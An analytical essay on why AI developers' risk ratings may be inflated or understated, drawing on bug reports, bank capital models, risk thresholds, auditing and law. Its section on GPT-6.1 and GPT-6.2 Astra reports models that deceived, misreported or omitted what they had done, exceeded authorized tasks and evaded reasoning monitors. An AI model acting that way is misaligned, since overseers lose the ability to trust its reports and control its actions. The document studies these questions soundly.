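| Project | Duplicate reports studied | Share with inconsistent labels |
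|---|---|---|
| OpenOffice | 422 | 28.9% |
| Mozilla | 1,471 | 36.6% |
| Eclipse | 4,965 | 50.8% |

These percentages make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it was. If four people called a bug "major" and a fifth called it "critical", all five reports counted as inconsistent, although six of the ten possible pairs of reports agreed. But little of the disagreement came from reports wrongly marked as duplicates. Two of the researchers read a sample of 437 groups with inconsistent labels and found that in 95% of them the reports described the same problem.

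Several premises of the inflation argument seem to hold for bug reports. Of 21 developers who answered a survey, 16 considered the severity label always or most of the time when they fixed a bug, and 14 used it to decide what to fix first. The survey was emailed to about 500 developers, so those who replied may not be typical. Earlier research found that the original label stays the same in more than 90% of reports, which suggests that exaggerated labels usually go uncorrected.

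The study shows only that reporters labeled bugs inconsistently. Tian and colleagues didn't test whether reporters exaggerated, or whether those who most needed a fix chose higher labels than others. Sometimes the same person reported the same bug twice with different labels. That person may have exaggerated the second time because nobody had fixed the bug, or may have judged it differently on another day.

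To detect inflated risk ratings, researchers would need to know what a rater had to gain. An AI company could ask uninvolved staff to rate the same evidence as a team that is requesting more engineers. Higher ratings from the team wouldn't prove inflation, because the team may know more or care more about its subject. But if the gap widened shortly before each budget decision and narrowed afterwards, honest disagreement probably wouldn't explain it. The company could also tell some raters that their scores will affect staffing and tell others that they won't, then compare the scores.

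### Remedies

Forced ranking, in which a company puts its risks in order, stops every team from giving its own risk the top score. If the highest risk gets six engineers and the next gets three, the biology and cybersecurity teams can't both get six. Each team would still argue for its own risk, so someone outside the teams has to decide the order. A ranking helps a company decide what to work on first, but it isn't useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because it doesn't show how large the risks are.

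A company could instead change how it divides the engineers. Under a rule called uniform allocation, each team gets an equal share unless it asks for less, and whatever it leaves goes to the other teams. If there are nine engineers, and the biology team asks for six and the cybersecurity team asks for three, both get what they asked for. If both need six, each gets 4.5, and neither would get more by asking for ten.

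Researchers tested such rules in laboratory experiments in Amsterdam and Tilburg, where participants acted as shops ordering from a supplier. The Zaragoza Logistics Center reports that participants ordered what they needed only 45% of the time under the uniform rule, even though honesty was the best strategy under that rule. They did so less than 10% of the time under two other rules, one of which divided supplies in proportion to orders.

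The uniform rule ignores how bad each risk is, which is a serious drawback for safety work. If both teams need six engineers, they get 4.5 each, even if one risk could kill thousands of people and the other would only embarrass the company. The rule also depends on teams not wanting more engineers than they need. A cybersecurity team that needs three but wants a larger department could ask for six and get 4.5.

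Raters who are separate from budget holders, and whose pay, staff and status don't depend on the rating, have little reason to push it up or down. Taking the median of several such raters' ratings would limit the effect of any one who did. But raters from outside the team working on a risk know less about it and depend on that team for evidence. The team can still influence them by choosing what to show, so they need the right to run their own tests. OpenAI doesn't fully separate the two roles, because the leaders who appoint its Safety Advisory Group also control the budget for safeguards.

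A budget holder also needs to know how much additional engineers would reduce each risk, which even an honest risk rating leaves out. Suppose three more engineers could reduce the biology risk from 5 expected deaths a year to 4.9, or the risk of a cyberattack on hospitals from 2 to 0.5. The biology risk is larger, but the engineers would prevent fifteen times as many deaths by working on the cyberattack risk.

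If a company assigned engineers according to how much they were expected to reduce risk, a team would gain less from overstating the risk it works on. The team could instead exaggerate how much its engineers would achieve, but that is often easier to check. For example, a team could predict how far a new filter will lower the success rate of test attacks, and someone outside the team could measure the rate three months later.

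Audits can deter exaggeration if they catch enough of it. When the cybersecurity team reported 6 instead of 3, it gained 1.5 engineers. If auditors catch one inflated rating in ten, the penalty has to be worth more than 15 engineers to deter this, which is more than the company has to divide. If they catch half, a penalty worth slightly more than three engineers is enough. Frequent checks with mild penalties are therefore more practical than rare checks with harsh ones.

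Auditors can check whether the evidence available at the time supported a rating, whether the team left out contrary results, and whether its more testable predictions came true. They shouldn't judge the rating by whether the catastrophe happened, because even when a warning about a 1 in 1,000 risk is correct, the catastrophe usually won't happen.

A company also has to examine low ratings, because if it investigates only alarms that came to nothing, its staff will learn to raise fewer of them. Anthropic's reviewers made their known mistakes by rating concerns too low. They dismissed warnings about flawed environments, and the company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing such warnings.

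## What a high rating costs or earns the company

A company can have reasons to prefer a low rating even if some of its teams would gain from a high one. At OpenAI, a High or Critical rating can delay a release until the company's leaders judge the safeguards sufficient. After OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, it withheld the model's strongest cyber abilities from most customers.

Delaying a release can be expensive in itself. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $40 billion in August 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). If a new model would add 5% to that (an invented figure), releasing it two months late would cost about $330 million in revenue. California's fines of up to $1 million per violation are small by comparison, and Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

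A high rating can also be good for the developer's business. A company that tests networks for weaknesses may take a "Critical" rating as a sign that the model could find flaws its own staff have missed. A high rating can also support the case for strict rules, which large developers can more easily afford to follow than small ones.

A company therefore profits most from a high capability rating combined with a judgment that the safeguards are sufficient, because it can then advertise the model's abilities and still release it. OpenAI gave Astra both and may have been right, but judging safeguards leaves more room for opinion than testing capabilities does. If commercial pressure distorts a developer's ratings, it probably does so mostly in its judgments about safeguards.

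### Limits that reward low estimates

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines what would happen if developers adopted risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Most developers use capability thresholds instead. The British nuclear regulator, for example, treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

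One of their main objections is that such a limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. AI risk estimates depend heavily on judgment, so a company could reach the result it wants and give it "an added veneer of plausibility".

A company might not have to distort its estimate much to get a model under a risk limit. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 5,000 chance of an outbreak per year, and the company's honest estimate is 1 in 4,000. If that estimate multiplies the probabilities of five steps, lowering each by a twentieth, for instance from 40% to 38%, brings the total to about 1 in 5,170, and the model passes. No reviewer could call any of the five changes unreasonable, since experts often disagree about such probabilities by far more.

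Koessler and her co-authors suggest giving each step of a risk scenario to a different assessor. For a biological attack, separate people would estimate how much a model helps with the idea, with acquiring the pathogen, and with magnifying, formulating and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step can't tell whether the total is near the limit. But somebody has to choose the assessors and multiply their estimates, and if that person works for the company, the incentive to keep the total under the limit remains. The proposal therefore also has outside assessors and regulators check the estimates, and regulators might even have to produce their own.

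A company could also stay under the limit by changing what the limit covers. If each category had a fixed limit, a developer could split biological weapons into known and new ones, and each might fall under the limit even if the two together would exceed it. In the US aerospace industry, the regulator had allowed for the number of categories, so the total barely changed when a single limit of 100 in a million replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch. An estimate covering twelve months would suit a company's yearly planning, but it would miss much of the harm from biological weapons, which can take several years to develop.

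The limit on acceptable risk can also vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A developer that set its own limit could choose one 100,000 times looser than another and still cite a precedent. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit.

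They nevertheless recommend risk thresholds, for several reasons. Risk thresholds apply to the harm itself, whereas capability thresholds can cover abilities that turn out to be harmless. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company hold biology and cybersecurity to the same standard and divide its safety resources between them, though they acknowledge that it could do this with estimates alone. Setting a limit in advance also stops a company from seeing an estimate first and then deciding that it is acceptable.

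The last of these reasons conflicts with their objection about low estimates. A company that hasn't fixed its limit can report an honest estimate and then argue that the risk is worth taking. Once it has fixed the limit, it can no longer make that argument, so anyone who wants the release has to push for a lower estimate.

Koessler and colleagues try to reduce this pressure by letting the risk threshold inform decisions without determining them. Companies would use it mainly to choose capability thresholds, and would then rely on those. If a model's estimated risk exceeded the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or run more tests, but it wouldn't automatically have to stop, so it would gain less from a low estimate. This also gives companies back some of the discretion the risk threshold was meant to remove. A company could find the risk too high and keep its capability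 threshold anyway, on the grounds that the model is very useful or the estimate unreliable. That still seems better than having no limit, since the company would at least have to explain its decision to someone.

### What banks did with their own models

Researchers can't yet measure whether AI developers skew their risk estimates in their own favor, but they have measured this for banks. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to pay. Under the international Basel II rules, many large banks could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. A bank that estimated a lower risk could hold less capital for the same loans, or lend more with the same capital.

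In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the change in Germany using records of individual loans. German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the banks' models with loans still under the older, simpler rules.

They found that the banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. When a model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default, for example, 2.5 to 3% typically did. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than the others, yet the banks held less capital against them.

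The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave to the regulator. Underreporting was also greater at banks that had more to gain from it. Some of it could still have been honest error, because the models were new and a financial crisis began soon after the rules changed.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines a different kind of estimate, the daily loss that a bank trading in financial markets says it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate figures should exceed its stated loss about 0.63 times a quarter. Banks exceeded it substantially more often in the quarter after their capital had fallen, so they understated their risk most when they could least afford to hold more capital. Regulators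 also increase a bank's capital requirement if it exceeds its figure more than four times in a year. The researchers used this jump in the penalty as a further test, and the results supported the same explanation.

Both studies separate dishonesty from honest error by using evidence other than the estimate itself, such as the interest rate or the bank's need for capital. Researchers could look for similar evidence at AI companies. For example, they could ask why a company would call a model's risk "very low" but refuse to let its own staff run it without special monitoring. Caution might explain one such case, but it would be a less convincing explanation for a pattern across many models.

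The parallel with banks is limited, though, because AI developers rate catastrophes that have never happened, so nobody can check their estimates against a record. Banks can check theirs because defaults are common enough to count. If a bank predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default and 2.5% do, it has 250 defaults where it expected 200, a gap that would rarely arise by chance if the loans failed independently.

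A bank generally saves some capital whenever it lowers its risk estimate, while an AI developer gains most when a small change in the estimate moves a model below a threshold. The temptation to lower the estimate should therefore be strongest for models close to a threshold. Unlike banks, AI developers might also sometimes attract customers by looking dangerous.

The comparison is more worrying for AI because AI developers usually rate their models without asking anyone for approval. Bank supervisors had to approve the German banks' models before the banks could use them, and the estimates still came out too low. Banks also had professional standards, so it is hard to cite such standards as a reason to dismiss the possibility that AI developers understate risk, though the bank studies don't show that they do.

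### Discretion in the frameworks

A company has less need to understate a risk if a high rating requires little of it. In their review of twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. The frameworks often don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Companies also tend to promise to develop mitigations later instead of specifying them in advance.

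The reviewers accept that this flexibility may be practical while the science is uncertain. It may also make ratings more honest, because a rater can report a high risk without stopping a release, but the rating then protects the public less. Neither stricter rules nor more accurate estimates would be enough alone, because a company with strict rules has a reason to lower its estimates, and one with loose rules can publish an accurate estimate and ignore it.

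Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which the reviewers warn could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. For example, two developers might have equally dangerous models that are almost ready. If each assumes the other will release its model anyway, each will rate the risk added by its own release as negligible. Both would then release their models, although the public would have been safer if both had waited.

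One argument for measuring added risk is that if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model prevents little harm and may deprive honest users of something valuable. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer added risk when AI increases an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. But they want developers to state it in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They also warn that if companies count the models they expect competitors to release, each could become reckless because it expects the others to be. Comparing a model only with what is already available would avoid this circular reasoning, but the first company to release would still lower the standard for everyone after it.

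### People who could object

In banks and other high-risk businesses, a chief risk officer or an internal auditor can challenge a rating that suits the people who want to sell the product. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies on whether they had an executive in charge of risk. The median score was 0%, and they found a similar position documented only at Anthropic. Seven of the companies also scored 0% for internal audit.

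These gaps are harder to excuse than missing probabilities, because companies have employed auditors for generations, while nobody knows how to estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system with much confidence. The median score in the governance part of the review was 20%, but a developer that adopted the best practice found among the twelve would score 75%. However, a company may have an internal auditor that its framework doesn't mention.

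Reorganizing staff can also change who is able to object. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent it. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over this work, with different people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly described the change as streamlining.

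OpenAI denies disbanding the team. It told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. TNW added this statement to the article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

Both accounts describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, but they differ over whether these specialists still form a team. For the ratings, it matters more who decides the specialists' pay and promotion. If they answer to managers with a product to launch, a high risk rating could hurt the same managers who judge their work. If they answer to the head of safety, as OpenAI says, they have more protection, although the head of safety still works for the chief executive.

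TNW also gives the case for splitting up such a team. Engineers may ignore a central team's warnings, while assessors who work beside them know the system better and can get things changed. But a central team can compare risks across subjects, and it has an identifiable leader whom the board or a regulator can question. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

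Nothing so far shows that the change led to lower ratings. OpenAI gave Astra its precautionary rating in early August, after the reported breakup.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further in September, when it abandoned a release because of its own tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October. In testing, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

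OpenAI's own researchers raised these concerns, and the company announced the decision publicly. This is some evidence that a developer won't always find a way to pass its own model. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that safety involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work.

But OpenAI had less to lose than the headlines suggest. thezvi notes that GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and quotes the Journal's report that OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions. The faults would also have annoyed paying customers, since a company that uses an assistant to update its accounts wants to know which changes the assistant made. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users.

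A company's commercial interest doesn't always align so well with public safety. A customer would notice an assistant that lied about its work, but probably not one that gave a stranger slightly better instructions for growing a pathogen. The shelving is therefore good evidence that OpenAI acts on bad results that would also hurt its product, but weaker evidence that it would act on risks that fall mostly on people who aren't its customers.

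OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after the decision and days before Anthropic was due to list its shares (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In the system card, OpenAI says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

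The first of these weaknesses resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so the results don't show whether GPT-6.2 is more honest than GPT-6.1. The new model may have improved a great deal, but unless OpenAI publishes its standard, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or a lower one.

### Do companies exaggerate the danger?

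Some critics suspect AI companies of overstating the risks. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger.

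Two years later David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening the public to get rules that would protect its business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the California law his company had supported exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million.

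Neither reply settles the matter. Hinton's reply shows that a person can fear AI without profiting from it, but Ng was talking about companies. Amodei's exemption protects start-ups but not a large competitor that gives its models away.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes talks about an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies intend to create it without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

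李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that report, says some people in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models. Meta and many of these developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but if their models became capable enough, they might later have to meet standards written by three of their rivals.

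Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He too has an interest in the outcome, since a common standard could delay Meta's releases.

The suspicion that companies exaggerate danger for publicity is more plausible for general warnings than for ratings. An executive can write an essay about the dangers of AI with little harm to the company, and any rules that follow will also apply to competitors. A company that rates its own model as dangerous faces restrictions and delays that its competitors don't. If it only wanted publicity, it would do better to warn about future models than to give a current one a Critical rating.

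This argument is weaker when the safeguards are already in place. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model that OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. The rating didn't prevent the launch, and customers could learn from it that the model was unusually good at research and programming. thezvi praised OpenAI for admitting the level openly, and he may be right, but a company with an impressive model would publish the same rating whether it wanted to be candid or to advertise.

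Outside tests could help distinguish these explanations. If developers regularly exaggerated, testers with the same access should keep finding that models are less capable than their ratings imply. But in the best-documented mistake so far, OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

### Who checks the rating

Outside reviewers can correct a company's bias only if they don't share it and someone is required to act on their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Most of these assessments are done under private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

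| Check | Who chooses the reviewers | Who pays | Can they change the rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Anthropic and METR agreed to it | METR takes no payment but has free use of models | No |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra | The institute uses its own staff, but needs access from OpenAI | The UK government | No |
| OpenAI's planned safety cases for training | OpenAI's own executives do the reviewing | OpenAI | They can withhold approval |
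| Outside evaluators under the EU Code | The developer | The developer, unless they work unpaid | No |
| European Commission under the AI Act | The Commission | The EU | It can demand changes or a withdrawal |
| Outside assessors under California's 2025 act | The developer, if it uses any | The developer, unless they work unpaid | No |

Reviewers who don't decide a rating can still influence it by publishing their findings. METR did this when it explained why Anthropic's evidence didn't support the company's conclusion. The effect is smaller when the company reports the results itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, but OpenAI wrote the card and decided the rating.

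In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat. This should make it harder for the company to show them only favourable evidence, and should let them begin a review without waiting for an invitation. But evaluators who share an office with the staff for years may come to see things as the staff do, and the company could presumably still overrule them.

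Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Auditors would choose their own measures and could adjust the scope of an audit if they found something unexpected. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

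They also want to find ways of paying auditors that depend less on the companies under review. An auditor who needs repeat business from a developer has a reason to rate its model leniently, as does the developer itself. A shared fund could reduce this problem if every developer paid into it and someone other than the developers assigned the auditors.

The paper ranks audits by how much confidence they provide, from level 1, the best of current practice, to level 4, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can carry out an audit at level 3 or 4 yet. The paper recommends that the most advanced developers move to level 2 soon, which would give auditors more confidential material and require them to rely less on the company's statements. Some co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, and these organisations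 could gain work or influence from the proposal. These co-authors also know from experience how companies restrict reviewers.

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, with the government giving final approval to its standards. SAFA would do part of this job by accrediting auditors, but without the government's approval of its standards. 李 lists two possible scientific advisers who know the field well: Beth Barnes, who founded METR, which reviews these companies, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The organisers had not yet approached everyone under consideration. The choice of advisers matters less than whether the three founding companies could replace an accreditor who was too strict.

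Under OpenAI's guidelines, as thezvi summarises them, the company would write a safety case before a training run begins, documenting why the run is safe. It would also invite staff to write down their objections, and seek approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Written objections let a later investigator see who gave a warning and how the executives answered it. But all three approvers work for OpenAI. thezvi would also like to give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that the decision isn't left to one level of management.

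### What the law requires

The California act signed in 2025 requires large developers to explain how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require an outside audit. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This rule covers both exaggeration and understatement, but would be difficult to enforce against either, because a developer whose estimate was too low by a factor of ten could usually show that some reasonable expert had agreed with it.

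The EU's Code of Practice requires more of the developers who sign it. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, compare the result with risk tiers they defined beforehand, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they look for evaluators and can't find any. Developers still define the tiers and appoint the evaluators, so Koessler and colleagues' objection that fixing the tiers in advance gives developers more to gain from a low estimate applies here too.

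The European Commission can counter that incentive. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to add mitigations or withdraw the model, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. No other reviewer in the table has comparable power over a company that disagrees. But the Commission has to find people who understand the models well enough to challenge the company's estimate, and it will depend on the company for much of the evidence.

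Legal rules can also change which risks a company rates. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but a year later it published a document to address California and EU requirements, and that document covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A regulator comparing ratings will therefore have to check which definition the company used for each, even when both ratings come from OpenAI.
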